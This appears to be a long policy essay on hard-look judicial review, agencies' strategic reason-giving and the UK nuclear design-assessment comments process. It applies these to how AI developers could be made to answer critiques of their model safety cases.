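| Truck drivers' hours, 2004 | The effect on drivers' health | The agency built a model of crash risk and kept the 11-hour driving limit |
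| Mutual fund boards, 2005 | The cost to funds, and an alternative based on disclosure | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the same rule again after a week, and lost again |

The battery and mutual fund cases would both count towards the 80%, because each agency stood by its decision. In the battery case, however, the EPA had run an experiment that could have proved it wrong. That is an improvement by the standards set out earlier, even though the decision stayed the same. The SEC had a week, which was hardly enough to run such a test, and it ignored data from funds that had already complied with the rule.

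The truck case shows why a judge may need to look at an answer twice. The agency used its new crash model in 2005 without first showing it to the public, and some of the model's results were hard to reconcile with the raw data. A court rejected the 11-hour driving limit again in 2007. The agency then explained the model, changed parts of it, took comments and sent it to other experts for review. The model ended up much better tested, and the agency kept the limit a second time.

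Bull and Ellig left out rules that the agency withdrew after losing, so the table only partly shows what remands do. They also can't show that the court caused every improvement they describe. The EPA, for instance, said that better software and data had made it possible to check compliance over 10,000 years.

### Judges' politics

Because hard-look review depends so much on judgement, judges may be stricter with policies they dislike. In 2008, Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein studied appeal judges' votes on whether decisions by the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board were arbitrary. Democratic appointees were far more likely to vote against conservative agency decisions than liberal ones. Republican appointees did the reverse, and both patterns were stronger when all three judges on a panel came from the same party. Miles and Sunstein doubted that hard-look review was working as a neutral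 safeguard, though they did not conclude that politics dominated the votes.

The study of individual votes is better evidence on whether judges are politically biased than Bull and Ellig's count of outcomes. Of the 16 decisions in which Bull and Ellig report that a court found fault, seven suggested that the agency had regulated too much and nine that it had regulated too little. We would expect a balance like this if judges were impartial, but also if conservative judges struck down strict rules about as often as liberal judges struck down lax ones.

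Jordan (2001), in *Judges, Ideology, and Policy in the Administrative State*, examined EPA rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back between 1985 and 1995 and asked whether the judges' decisions on substance seemed to follow their ideology or a principled reading of the case. Jordan reports that the results contrast sharply with the studies that found partisan voting. But the database contained only remands, so the study could not detect whether judges who wrote principled opinions when agencies lost were also readier to excuse similar flaws in rules they liked.

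A judge of AI safety cases might have different biases. Opinions on AI risk do not follow party lines neatly, but specialists could still divide into those who expect catastrophe and those who think the fear is exaggerated. Miles and Sunstein's finding about panels suggests including both on a panel, so that a member whose bias makes them lenient or harsh has to persuade a colleague who does not share it.

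### Does review stop agencies from acting?

The main complaint about hard-look review is that it leads to ossification, where rulemaking slows or stops because defending each rule has become too burdensome. In *Demystifying Deossification*, Seidenfeld (1997) sets out the argument that an agency cannot know in advance which issues a court will think important, so it analyses all of them, including those it considers peripheral. The law professor Thomas McGarity complained that agencies must prepare answers to any contention a court might believe, "no matter how ridiculous they may appear to agency staff".

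According to Seidenfeld, critics expect two harms from this: agencies will issue fewer rules than the public needs, and they will find ways to set policy without rulemaking. They may decide it case by case, or publish policy statements that companies feel obliged to follow even though nobody had a formal chance to comment. A developer could similarly move its safety claims out of a report that it has to defend and into blog posts that it doesn't.

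NHTSA is the usual example. *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law* (Coglianese 2002) describes a well-known study in which Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that court defeats in the early 1970s drove the agency away from writing safety standards. By their account, it adopted most of its standards before 1974, issued no new ones after 1976, and turned instead to recalling defective cars because judges interfered less with recalls. In *State Farm*, though, judges pushed NHTSA toward regulating by making it defend its decision to drop a safety requirement.

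In 1991 the law professor Richard Pierce argued that strict court review had left the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) demoralised and unable to make new choices, and that the country would probably face serious power shortages unless the courts relented. Rossi (1994) checked this prediction in *Redeeming Judicial Review* and found that the industry was changing quickly, partly because of FERC's own decisions. Congress had also given the agency wider powers in 1992.

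Rossi also thought Pierce had blamed judges for limits that Congress had set. FERC had held back from some reforms because its statute did not clearly allow them, and more lenient judges would not have changed that. Rossi rejected the claim that court review had paralysed the agency, but found some support for the weaker claim that review makes rules more expensive and so pushes an agency towards setting policy case by case.

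In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) looked for ossification in how many rules the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990, and how quickly. That period includes the rise of hard-look review. They found only weak and mixed evidence, and the department could still issue many rules fairly quickly. Coglianese also calls the evidence mixed and notes that courts have reversed few rules.

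Counts like these can miss the problem because they weigh every rule equally and cannot include rules that officials never proposed. A change to a hunting season and a limit on a toxic chemical each count as one rule, but hardly anyone sues over a hunting season. If review discourages an agency from attempting its five most important rules in a decade, the total barely changes.

Courts may have made controversial rules slower and more expensive, and perhaps discouraged a few, but the evidence overall is against the claim that they brought rulemaking to a halt. Other requirements have also slowed rules and made them more expensive. Seidenfeld notes that Congress and the White House also demand analyses of rules' effects on the environment, small businesses and the economy. By April 1988 the EPA had met only 15 of the 66 deadlines in a hazardous waste law, partly because it lacked money and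 staff.

### Proposals to change the test

Shapiro and Murphy propose reducing this burden by letting an agency defend its rule in court with reasons it thought of afterwards, as long as those reasons use information that the public could examine during the comment process. Agencies could then write shorter explanations, and companies would gain less by flooding them with minor objections in the hope that one goes unanswered. This might have saved the EPA's ozone plan if the agency's later argument that the number of states did not matter had relied only on such information.

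Accepting late answers would give an agency less reason to think about an objection while it can still change the rule. The laboratory experiments suggest that accountability helps most at that stage. For AI, a compromise might be to accept a late answer only if it contains a new test result, because a test, unlike an argument written for the occasion, can go against the developer.

US lawyers are debating whether hard-look review should survive. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to agencies about what an ambiguous statute means. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, argues that judges should still defer heavily to an agency's policy choices, so that they do not replace the experts' judgement with their own.

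Claeys would consider abolishing hard-look review. He points out that "arbitrary" had a much narrower meaning in 1946 and that hard-look review lets judges block policies that people voted for. In December 2025, for example, a district court set aside President Trump's order halting approvals of new wind-energy projects. The departments concerned had given no reason for the change except the president's instruction. Justice William Rehnquist similarly argued in his partial dissent in *State Farm* that a change of administration is a reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider its programmes.

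Pierce, who blamed the courts in 1991, now wants them to keep a strong version of the duty to give reasons and to apply it to presidents as well. According to The Regulatory Review, he thinks this would stop policy from swinging between extremes whenever the presidency changes. Two other contributors to the debate, Robert Glicksman and William Buzbee, also want to keep the duty. Glicksman adds that courts should distinguish carefully between a poor agency process and an unreasonable result.

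Claeys's argument about democracy applies to a public regulator but not to a developer, because nobody elected the developer. A rule that made a developer explain why it had raised a risk threshold would not override any choice made by voters. The argument from expertise does apply to developers, but a judge can deal with it by checking whether an answer meets the objection and leaving unresolved scientific disputes to specialists.

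### With and without a judge

A duty to answer can have some effect even if nobody enforces it. Anthropic had no such duty, yet it corrected several claims after METR questioned them, though it left some simple requests unmet. For companies less willing to answer critiques, the best comparison comes from agencies' economic analyses.

Since 1981, presidents have ordered agencies to compare the costs and benefits of their major rules, while giving the public no right to sue over a bad analysis. Coglianese describes a study by Robert Hahn and colleagues of nearly 50 major rules issued under this system. Agencies had put numbers on the costs and benefits of different options for only about a quarter of the rules, although the president's order required them to compare those options. White House staff review these analyses, so there is some enforcement, but agencies still often did the work poorly.

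The SEC's experience suggests that court review can improve an agency's analysis. The SEC lost several cases between 2005 and 2011 because its economic analysis was incomplete. Eight months after the last defeat, its chief economist and general counsel issued instructions to involve economists from the start of each rule. Previously, economists had often analysed a rule after others had written it. Bull and Ellig cite a study by Ellig which found that the quality of the SEC's analysis then improved substantially. This is one agency, and Ellig was already arguing for more court review, but the improvement extended to rules that no judge had reviewed.

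The earlier model of a developer's incentives helps explain why a judge matters. In that model, the developer fixes a flaw when its expected loss from leaving it, p × L, is greater than the cost of the fix, C. Now add a judge who can reject the developer's answer, at a cost to the developer of R. Let b be the chance of rejection if the developer answers without fixing anything, and g the chance of rejection if it answers after making the fix. The developer now makes the fix when

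p × L + (b − g) × R > C

In the earlier example, the developer's expected loss after release was $6 million and the fix cost $10 million, so without a judge the developer doesn't make the fix. Suppose a rejection costs the developer $12 million, and a judge rejects 60% of answers without a fix and 10% of answers with one. This adds $6 million to the expected loss from not making the fix. The total is now $12 million, which is more than the fix costs, so the developer makes it.

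A less discerning judge who rejects 60% of the first kind and 50% of the second adds only $1.2 million, and the developer again does nothing. This judge is harsher overall but influences the developer less, because fixing the problem barely improves the chance of acceptance. Unpredictable review therefore has the drawbacks that critics of ossification describe and few of the benefits.

Expertise, a precise standard and a mixed panel would all help a judge tell good answers from bad ones, but the judge also needs enough time. Stiglitz, in *Deference Realities* (2026), used language models to study about 500,000 court decisions going back to 1875. He found no consistent link between how much deference the law required on questions of statutory meaning and how often agencies won. He suggests looking instead at practical limits such as judges' caseloads and staff, since courts cannot examine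 most cases from scratch. Hard-look review raises different legal questions, but the same limits apply. A panel with 200 disputes and two employees would approve most answers, whatever its rules required.

Ordinary courts are also too slow to be the first judge of an AI safety case. After the rulings in the table, OSHA took about two years to finish its work on ethylene oxide, and the EPA took six years to extend the period for nuclear waste. Users may have moved to another model long before then. The evidence favours a small technical panel that can rule within weeks on whether an answer meets the objection. A court could then check that the panel followed its own rules and had no conflict of interest.

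Such a panel would need the power to ask for more than a better explanation. When a court sent a rule back as arbitrary, agencies usually kept their policy, and some developers would likewise resubmit the same decision with more careful wording. If the objection is that a test is missing, the panel should be able to require the developer to run it or withdraw the claim.

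## When answers are written to survive review

A developer that has to satisfy a panel can fix its safety case or look for reasons the panel will accept. Strategic reason-giving means choosing stated reasons because they will survive review, whether or not they drove the decision. Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, quotes the legal scholar Martin Shapiro, who wrote in 1988 that US agencies mostly lie about their reasons and hire more lawyers to help their decisions survive in court.

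Lying is only the crudest method. Suppose the developer in the earlier example released its assistant with web search on because a rival was about to launch a similar product. When the biologist objects, the developer could answer in any of these ways without fixing anything:

- **A false reason.** "We kept search on because the model uses it too badly for it to matter." Nobody at the company thought about this before the release.
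- **A true but secondary reason.** Staff did know that the model used search badly, but the company would have released it anyway.
- **A policy choice presented as science.** "Our research shows that scores below 50% are safe." The research produced the scores, and the company chose the 50%.
- **A vague commitment.** "We take search into account and will continue to monitor it." No test result could contradict this.

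A writer usually picks such answers knowingly, whereas the people in Tetlock's experiments who defended a settled view had convinced themselves.

### A reason found after the decision

In March 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act.

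The U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) describes where this reason came from. Ross began working on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record suggests that he was then considering voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted it, but thought it was his job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Department of Justice to ask for the data. When that failed, Commerce staff suggested the Justice Department's civil rights division, which showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff then helped with the letter requesting the question. The Justice Department later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

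The Court voted five to four to send the decision back because the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived". But in the same case, a different group of five justices found the decision reasonable on the evidence. A judge who read only the published explanation would probably have accepted it. The Court had reason to doubt it because the challengers had obtained more than 12,000 pages of internal documents.

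A panel that saw only a developer's written answer would lack that advantage. To detect a false reason, it would need the company's internal messages or interviews with staff. When METR tried to check Anthropic's answers in 2025, it managed only one interview.

Even a developer that the panel caught could try again. Thorlin (2021), in *Can Agencies Lie?*, explains how Ross might have reissued the census decision with the same justification. He could have asked for detailed memos on voting rights, said repeatedly that the subject was crucial and added a few pieces of new evidence. In the new record, Ross would have appeared to consider voting rights before deciding. He had too little time before the census to try this, but a developer could do it in weeks.

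### Whether the real motive matters

In law, a pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* (Murray, 2020) argues that the Court was wrong to forbid pretexts. Murray would let a reasonable justification stand even if it hides the agency's real thinking, unless the agency relied on something the law forbids, such as race.

Murray argues that the ban catches very few deceptions. The Court said judges may not reject a stated reason just because the agency also had undisclosed reasons. An agency can therefore leave out its main reason, or list several false ones, as long as it includes one it believes. Officials who know this will hide their motives more carefully, so the ban might produce better deception instead of more honesty.

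Murray also argues that having to give reasons makes officials weigh the pros and cons, even when the reasons they publish are insincere. This argument is less convincing, because an official who needs a pretext has usually decided already. Ross's staff were looking for support for a decision, and the experiments on accountability suggest that people think least critically once they have made up their minds.

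Thorlin supports pretext review but sets out two more objections to it. The public loses a justified policy when a court strikes it down because of the motive behind it, and the law does not normally require people to do the right thing for the right reasons. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit obeys the law whether out of concern for others or fear of a fine.

An organisation may also have no single motive. Thorlin imagines a Secretary of the Interior whose career staff have researched jet skis carefully and want to ban them from park waterways. The Secretary has no opinion and signs the order to avoid antagonising them. The staff believe the published reason, but the Secretary, who made the decision, never thought about it. A developer could easily be in the same position, with a safety team that believes the argument and a chief executive who cares about the launch date.

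The majority replied that agencies give reasons so that courts and the public can scrutinise them, and that accepting invented ones would make review "an empty ritual". Thorlin adds that an agency with a strong case would normally have used it, so a pretext suggests that the policy has few real benefits. He proposes that if a dishonest agency tried to issue the same rule again, it should lose the usual benefit of the doubt and face stricter review.

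A developer's motive matters more when readers of its safety case have to take more on trust. If the developer publishes test results showing that search makes no difference, the biologist can check them, and it hardly matters why the developer ran the test. But if the developer asks the panel to rely on its staff's judgement, the panel has to ask whether the staff really made that judgement. Motive also matters for the next model. If that model uses search well, a developer that never relied on its stated reason will look for another one instead of changing its decision.

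### Leaving out the main reason

Agencies more often publish reasons that are true but incomplete. Watts, in *Proposing a Place for Politics in Arbitrary and Capricious Review*, gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate teenage smoking in the 1990s. President Clinton actively helped direct the work and announced the final rule himself in the White House Rose Garden. In its official explanation, the agency relied on law, science and expertise, and barely hinted at his role.

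Watts thinks agencies do this because they expect courts to give them credit only for technical reasons, and proposes that courts also accept some political reasons if the agency discloses them. An agency could say that the president had made an environmental problem a priority, but it could not defend a rule as a reward for the president's supporters. Watts expects this to separate science from politics more effectively, since officials would have less need to disguise political reasons as scientific ones.

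A panel could similarly let developers state commercial reasons. A developer might write that it kept search on because customers wanted it, and that it accepted some extra risk. It would then have less need to exaggerate what its 30% score proved, and readers would know why it had accepted the risk, though this wouldn't show that the product was safe. But the developer would have to trust the panel not to punish it for being candid. Watts sees a similar obstacle in government, where both agencies and courts would have to change their habits.

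### The science charade

In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, Wagner (1995) argues that agencies exaggerate how much science contributes to limits on toxic chemicals so they can avoid accountability for the policy choices involved.

Setting a limit for a chemical takes two steps. Officials first choose how much risk to accept, such as harm to one person in a million, which is openly a value judgement. They then work out what concentration would produce that risk. This second step relies on an assumption, although it looks purely scientific. Experiments can show how high doses of formaldehyde affect the number of nasal tumours in laboratory mice, but not what low doses do to people, so somebody has to assume how the risk falls as the dose falls.

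Invented figures show how much the risk estimate depends on that assumption. Suppose a high dose gives tumours to 20% of mice, people react as mice do, and the public breathes a thousandth of that dose. If risk falls in proportion to the dose, 200 people in a million will get tumours. If it falls with the square of the dose, the figure is 0.2 in a million. Both estimates come from the same experiment, but only the second is below a limit of one in a million.

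Wagner's best-known example is the EPA's 1979 ozone standard. Conrad (2003) reports in *The Reverse Science Charade* that the agency published 15 pages of scientific justification, although the science could only narrow the choice to a wide range. Douglas Costle, who ran the EPA at the time, later conceded that the choice "was a value judgment". According to Conrad, the chief motive was protection from judges. Courts had overturned rules that rested openly on policy, so agencies presented their decisions as expert analysis, hoping that judges would defer to them more.

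Nielson (2026) argues in *The "Science Charade" After 'Chevron'* that *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, may have strengthened this incentive. Suppose Congress lets an agency restrict a chemical if it harms public health, but the officials mainly want to protect birds. Before the ruling, they could argue that "public health" might include birds. Now they have more reason to overstate the evidence of harm to people.

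Courts sometimes notice when an agency hasn't justified an assumption. In a case that Nielson worked on, a federal fisheries agency assumed that salmon would be exposed to lethal levels of pesticide continuously for 96 hours, and it never explained why this matched real conditions. A trial court accepted the assumption, but an appeals court rejected it. The EPA had already called the assumption unreasonable, which probably helped.

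These individual cases don't show how common the charade is, and Nielson doesn't claim that agencies do it all the time. But AI developers could do it too. A test can establish that the assistant answers 30% of laboratory questions correctly, but not that 50% is the right red line, because that depends partly on how much risk people should accept. Wagner would require agencies to separate the science from the policy, and would have courts check that they had done so accurately. A panel could ask a developer to label every threshold as a measurement, a choice or a mixture, and to explain the choices.

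Conrad, a lawyer for the chemical industry's trade association, warns about the opposite trick, in which regulators sometimes exaggerate the limits of science to make room for the cautious assumptions they prefer. He argues that better models of how chemicals move through the body are turning some policy questions into testable ones. His employer stood to gain from fewer cautious assumptions, but developers could exaggerate uncertainty in the same way. For example, "Nobody knows how to measure this risk" would be a poor reply to the biologist, who has asked for a test that the developer already knows how to run.

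### Changing the evidence first

An official who controls the evidence does not need to write a misleading explanation. In *Deregulation Using Stealth "Science" Strategies*, McGarity and Wagner (2019) describe how political appointees under both parties have altered the scientific record so that the policy they wanted seemed to follow from it. Their methods fall into three groups:

- They change the record for one decision, for example by dropping a study, adjusting a computer model or rewriting a report.
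- They cut the scientists' budgets and staff, or move control of the scientific record to people they trust.
- They change the general rules about who reviews the science or which research counts.

In 2017, for example, the Department of the Interior stopped a nearly finished study of the health risks of mountaintop mining after spending almost $500,000 on it. If an official had later written that there was no conclusive study of those risks, the statement might have been true.

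McGarity and Wagner looked only at deregulation, but they note that an administration seeking excessively strict rules could use many of the same methods. A developer could use them too. If managers cancel the test with search turned on, the safety team can truthfully report that no test has shown a problem, and the panel could read that answer closely without finding a flaw in its logic.

The proposed remedy is a firewall that would let agency scientists finish reviewing the evidence before policy officials could influence the review. A developer could do the same by having its safety team complete and store its assessment before anyone responsible for the launch comments on it. The panel could then compare the stored version with the published one.

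Critics can also have motives of their own. Wagner (2005), in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality*, warns that contests over science between interest groups further blur the line between scientific and policy judgements. Someone who wants to stop all frontier AI development might present that view as a technical objection to a test. The panel should still answer the technical point, but a firewall inside the company won't protect the panel from critics who do this.

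### Vagueness as a defence

Every precise claim gives a critic something to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a panel has a 5% chance of faulting any one checkable claim, and that the claims are independent. The chance that it faults at least one is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

where n is the number of checkable claims. That comes to 87% for a report with 40 such claims and 40% for a report with ten. A developer could therefore halve its chance of trouble by turning 30 precise claims into vague ones, with no change to the model.

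There is good evidence that officials avoid scrutiny, but less evidence that they do it by writing vaguely. They can set policy outside formal rules, as critics of ossification describe, or avoid leaving a record. McGarity and Wagner report an unnamed EPA official's account that political appointees avoided memos and emails when they held back an assessment of formaldehyde in 2018, relying instead on "a children's game of telephone".

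The published documents seem to have become longer and more detailed under review, because courts reject rules with gaps in their reasoning. In one case that Stephenson describes, a court threw out an OSHA rule that set limits for 428 substances in workplace air because, for most of them, OSHA had cited a few studies without explaining why they led to the limit it chose. OSHA could hardly have avoided this by being vague, since a workplace limit needs a number. A developer has more freedom to be vague, because it can write a whole safety framework around phrases such as "significant uplift" and "appropriate safeguards".

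Reviewers can remove the advantage of vague answers by treating vagueness as a flaw. METR did this when it asked Anthropic to specify the capabilities needed for sabotage, and Anthropic's revision met the objection. One case can't show how developers would behave if a bad answer carried a penalty.

A developer can be honest about uncertainty without being vague. "We expect a score between 25% and 40% with search on" expresses uncertainty, but a test could still prove it wrong. Conrad similarly argues that regulators should publish the full range of risk estimates for chemicals so that others can see how each assumption affects the result.

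### What an expensive answer can show

A judge might learn something from a long and careful answer even without being able to follow it. Stephenson reasons that an agency has limited staff and money, so it will spend heavily on an explanation only when it values the policy highly. If the agency and the court want broadly similar things, that spending is a sign that the court would value the policy too.

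In his example, OSHA is considering a rule that would save between 0 and 20 lives a year, with every number equally likely. Only OSHA knows the true figure. OSHA thinks the rule is worthwhile if it saves more than 12 lives, but the court's threshold is 18. If OSHA issues the rule with no explanation, the court can infer that the figure is between 12 and 20. The average of that range is 16, which is below the court's threshold, so the court strikes the rule down.

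Now suppose OSHA puts so much work into its explanation that the effort costs it as much as losing four lives' worth of benefit. It would do that only if the rule saved at least 16 lives. The court's estimate rises to 18, and it upholds the rule without understanding any of the toxicology. If x is what OSHA spends, measured in lives, the court's estimate is

(12 + x + 20) ÷ 2

which reaches 18 when x is 4. Stephenson doesn't think judges are really this ignorant. He assumes it in order to separate the effect of an explanation's cost from the effect of its content. His model also puts ossification in a better light, because the rules that agencies abandon as too expensive to defend are the ones they value least.

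The model depends on the assumptions that the judge can estimate roughly how much effort the explanation took, and that the agency tends to gain more from policies that better serve whatever the court cares about.

Stephenson tests the second assumption by giving OSHA a political motive as well, also worth anything from 0 to 20 lives. OSHA now acts if the total exceeds 10, while the court wants 15 actual lives saved. He calculates that OSHA can convince the court by spending 10. But he treats every total as equally likely, and two independent quantities add up to a middling total more often than an extreme one. Once this is corrected, spending 10 brings the court's estimate to only about 13.3 lives. The signal still works, but OSHA would have to spend 15.

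Stephenson accepts that the signal fails completely if an agency cares only about things the court considers irrelevant. A company is closer to this extreme than OSHA is. It profits from a release mainly through sales, and the skills that make a model valuable to a drug company may also make it useful to someone building a weapon. A company's effort in answering critiques may therefore show only that the release is lucrative. Companies do lose money and customers when their products cause harm, so their interests partly overlap with the public's, but a panel would be unwise to infer from a company's effort that its model is safe.

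### A worked example for a company

The cost of answering could still help if an unsound safety case is harder to defend than a sound one. In this illustration, a release is worth 100 to the developer, which must first give the panel a convincing answer. That answer costs more if the safety case is unsound.

| | Sound safety case | Unsound safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a convincing answer | 5 | 40 |
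| Gain after paying for it | 95 | 60 |
| Cost if a language model helps | 1 | 3 |
| Gain after paying for it | 99 | 97 |

The unsound case costs eight times as much to defend, but the developer defends it anyway because it still gains 60. To deter the developer, the expected penalty for a bad answer has to exceed 60. If the panel detects one bad answer in four, the penalty itself has to exceed 240. Once a language model has cut the costs to 1 and 3, those thresholds rise to 97 and 388.

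If the panel wrongly rejected 10% of sound answers, the larger penalty would reduce honest developers' payoff by about 39 on average, and they would still gain about 60 from the release.

If the panel can block the release but can't fine anyone, a developer that it catches loses the 100 and whatever it spent on the answer. The panel would have to catch more than 60% of unsound cases to deter developers from submitting them. Once language models have made the answers cheap, it would have to catch more than 97%, because a developer with almost nothing to lose by trying will submit nearly anything.

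Current fines are far too small to fill the gap. If the release is worth $100 million, the expected penalty has to exceed $60 million even without a language model, but California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

### When a language model drafts the answer

In a 2006 model, Stephenson predicts that an agency gets no lasting benefit from becoming better at writing records, because courts eventually notice and demand more. If AI makes answers easier to draft, a panel could likewise ask for longer and more thorough ones.

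In the worked example, suppose both costs rise in proportion to what the panel demands. Before language models, the panel could deter the unsound case by demanding a little over 2.5 times as much, which would raise the cost of defending that case above 100 and the cost of defending the sound one to about 12.5. With language models, the panel would have to demand, and read, more than 33 times as much, which would raise the honest developer's cost to about 33.

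Stephenson also assumed that a judge could estimate the effort behind an answer, and so distinguish thousands of hours of skilled work from something that interns "slapped together in a couple of days". Language models weaken this assumption because they can give a hasty answer the length, polish and references of a careful one. Frontier developers would have an additional advantage, since they build the best of these models.

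The company may also lose the benefit that Posner saw in writing one's own reasons. If a model drafts the reply to the biologist and a lawyer approves it, perhaps nobody at the company will have thought about web search.

AI can also make real evidence easier to produce. If an agent can rerun the laboratory test with search enabled in an afternoon, the developer has less excuse for responding with an essay instead of new test results.

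### What is hard to fake

A panel should therefore give little credit for length or polish, and more for things that a developer with an unsound case would struggle to produce.

New data is harder to fake than an argument, since a test can fail. Inventing a result is fraud, which an employee could expose. Choosing among real results is easier. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer runs ten independent versions and publishes only the best, the chance that it has a pass to show is

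1 − 0.8¹⁰

or about 89%. The developer should therefore have to list every version it ran and give the panel the raw results.

Naming the test in advance removes most of this freedom. The developer, the biologist and the panel could agree on the questions, the search tool and the score that counts as a failure before the test is run. An unsafe model's chance of passing then goes back to 20%. They should also agree on what will happen after a failure, such as removing search from the product. The panel then has less need to investigate motives, because the developer has said in public what would change its decision.

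In the worked example with a language model, a panel that can only block the release needs to catch more than 97% of unsound cases, so a test that catches 80% would not be enough by itself. It would be enough with a fine of about 22 on top of the lost release. If the panel caught only a quarter of unsound cases, the fine would have to be about 289.

Some objections take months of work to resolve, and until then the best available answer may be a commitment with a deadline, such as "We will publish the results with search on by 1 March, and switch search off if they are not ready." Anyone can check whether that commitment was kept, which is not possible with "We will continue to monitor search" because it doesn't specify an action or a date.

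A developer could still miss the date or quietly drop the commitment. Putting the commitment in its safety framework would make that harder in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

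## Organisations that must already answer safety critics

A federal agency that answers public comments is usually defending a rule that others must follow. Reactor designers, hospitals and listed companies sometimes have to answer criticism of their own products, conduct or reports, which is closer to an AI developer's position. Their duties differ mainly in whether a poor reply leads to nothing or to an expert who keeps asking questions.

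### Comments on nuclear reactor designs

A company with a new type of reactor can ask UK regulators to assess the design before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses safety and security. The Environment Agency in England and Natural Resources Wales in Wales assess radioactive waste and other environmental effects. The company submits a safety case. If the regulators are satisfied, they declare the design acceptable, but a future operator still needs permits for each site.

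During the assessment, the designer must publish its submissions and answer comments from anyone who sends them. The process is voluntary, so this duty comes from the designer's agreement with the regulators. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Comments Process* (2023) sets out the current procedure:

1. Critics comment through the designer's website or by post. They can also comment anonymously through an office that the regulators share.
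2. The designer gives each comment a reference number and sends the regulators a copy.
3. It aims to reply within 30 days. If it can't, it sends a holding reply that says when the answer will come.
4. If the designer thinks a comment falls outside its responsibilities, it tells the regulators, who make the final decision on whether it must answer.
5. The regulators read the comments and replies, and use them in their assessment where they are relevant.

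The fourth step stops the designer from dismissing awkward comments as irrelevant. The designer may withhold commercial or security information, but it should answer as far as it can and explain why it left something out.

The procedure does much less to ensure that the answers are good. The designer only has to respond to the comment as written, and a critic who finds the reply evasive must submit a new comment. The rules specify no penalty for a late or empty reply. The designer still has some reason to be careful, because the regulators who read its replies also decide whether to accept its design.

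The completed assessments of two reactors show how people used the procedure. The UK ABWR is a boiling water reactor designed by Hitachi-GE, and the UK HPR1000 is a pressurised water reactor from a company owned by the Chinese firm CGN and the French firm EDF.

| | UK ABWR | UK HPR1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Designer took comments | January 2014 to August 2017 | November 2017 to September 2021 |
| Comments the designer answered | 83 | 73 |
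| Responses to the environmental regulators' own consultation | 35 | 52 |
| Environmental regulators' decision | Acceptable, with 17 matters left for a future operator | Acceptable, with 45 matters left for a future operator |

Each designer therefore received about two comments a month on a safety case that runs to many volumes. In *Comments process on UK HPR1000 nuclear technology ends*, Bradwell B, the company planning to build that reactor in Essex, said this was similar to the response in earlier assessments.

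### Did the comments change anything?

The Environment Agency hired independent evaluators to study public involvement in the UK ABWR assessment. Icarus Collective's *Evaluation of the consultation and engagement on the Generic Design Assessment* (2018) mostly covers the regulators' consultation and public meetings, with less on the designer's website. The evaluators interviewed 12 people from the regulators and eight members of the public or interest groups, and observed a national workshop.

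The evaluators found that public involvement had done more for openness, relationships and trust than for the technical assessment. The regulators' assessors didn't expect it to change their preliminary conclusions much. The evaluators gave three explanations: the assessors had already done thorough work and were confident in it, many people wanted to talk about energy policy or a particular site, and few outsiders had the time or expertise to challenge a reactor design in detail. A participant from a campaign group said that such groups had become poorer since the 2008 recession and struggled to find the resources to respond.

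The assessors gave this view while the regulators were still considering the consultation responses, so it was partly a forecast. One official did recall "a few occasions" on which responses had led to changes, and thought that was good value. In their final decision, Natural Resources Wales and the Environment Agency say they sent Hitachi-GE further queries after the consultation where they needed more detail. Some of those queries may have improved the safety case, but the regulators didn't count them.

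The evidence on trust is also mixed. Most of the regulators' staff thought that meeting the public built confidence on balance, but local participants were divided. Some appreciated the explanations, while one called the consultation "window dressing". The regulators had invited Hitachi-GE to the meetings to answer technical questions, and some people took its presence as a sign that the company and the regulators were working together.

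Icarus Collective reported general agreement that the designer's comments website had worked well, and that comments posted there were more technical than those made at the meetings. The evaluation does not trace any change in the design or safety case to any of those 83 comments.

The designer of the UK HPR1000 nuclear reactor published a summary of the comments it received, with its answers. In UK HPR1000's *Common comment themes*, one person asked why the design has no core catcher, a structure that holds molten fuel if it escapes from the reactor vessel. The designer answered that operators could flood the space around the vessel with water to keep the molten fuel inside, and named the chapter of its safety report that covers severe accidents. An engineer could check this answer by calculating whether the water would remove heat fast enough.

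In another answer, the designer said the quality of the reactor's parts would be "ensured and assured" through its design and quality management arrangements, which gives a critic nothing to test. These answers are summaries, so the individual replies may have been better. The page doesn't describe any change that the designer made because of a comment.

The Environment Agency replied separately to each point in its own consultation. In its replies on management systems, waste strategy, pollution control and discharges, it doesn't say that any response changed a conclusion. But one objection led it to look for more evidence.

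Agency staff had told an online meeting that reactors of this type release too little alpha radiation to detect. An attendee disagreed, citing a United Nations table of radioactive particles that such reactors had released into the air. The Agency replied that the table did not identify the particles and that none of the substances named in the accompanying text emitted alpha radiation. After further comments, it checked the calculations for the reactor's cooling water. Alpha activity there was about a millionth of the activity from corroded metal, which supported the staff's original statement.

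Like the EPA's test of burning car batteries, this check could have proved the Agency wrong, so it was worth doing even though it didn't change the conclusion.

In other cases the Agency had already found the problem. A professional auditor complained that the consultation documents gave little evidence of a sound system for managing changes to the design. The Agency replied that it had already found shortcomings in this area, required the designer to deal with them, and then inspected the results. Another respondent asked why the reactor's estimated discharges were no lower than those of earlier designs. The Agency had already asked the designer to explain this.

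The regulators' questions carry more weight than the public's because regulators can send a designer a query, a formal observation that requires new work, or an "issue" that blocks approval until the designer resolves it. When the UK HPR1000 consultation began, the Environment Agency listed six unresolved matters that might have become blocking issues. Its *Generic design assessment of the UK HPR1000 design* (2022) reports that it closed all six after receiving further information. The Agency's *Assessing new nuclear power station designs* (2023) gives the number of lesser findings as 45 both before and after the consultation, though the wording of some may have changed.

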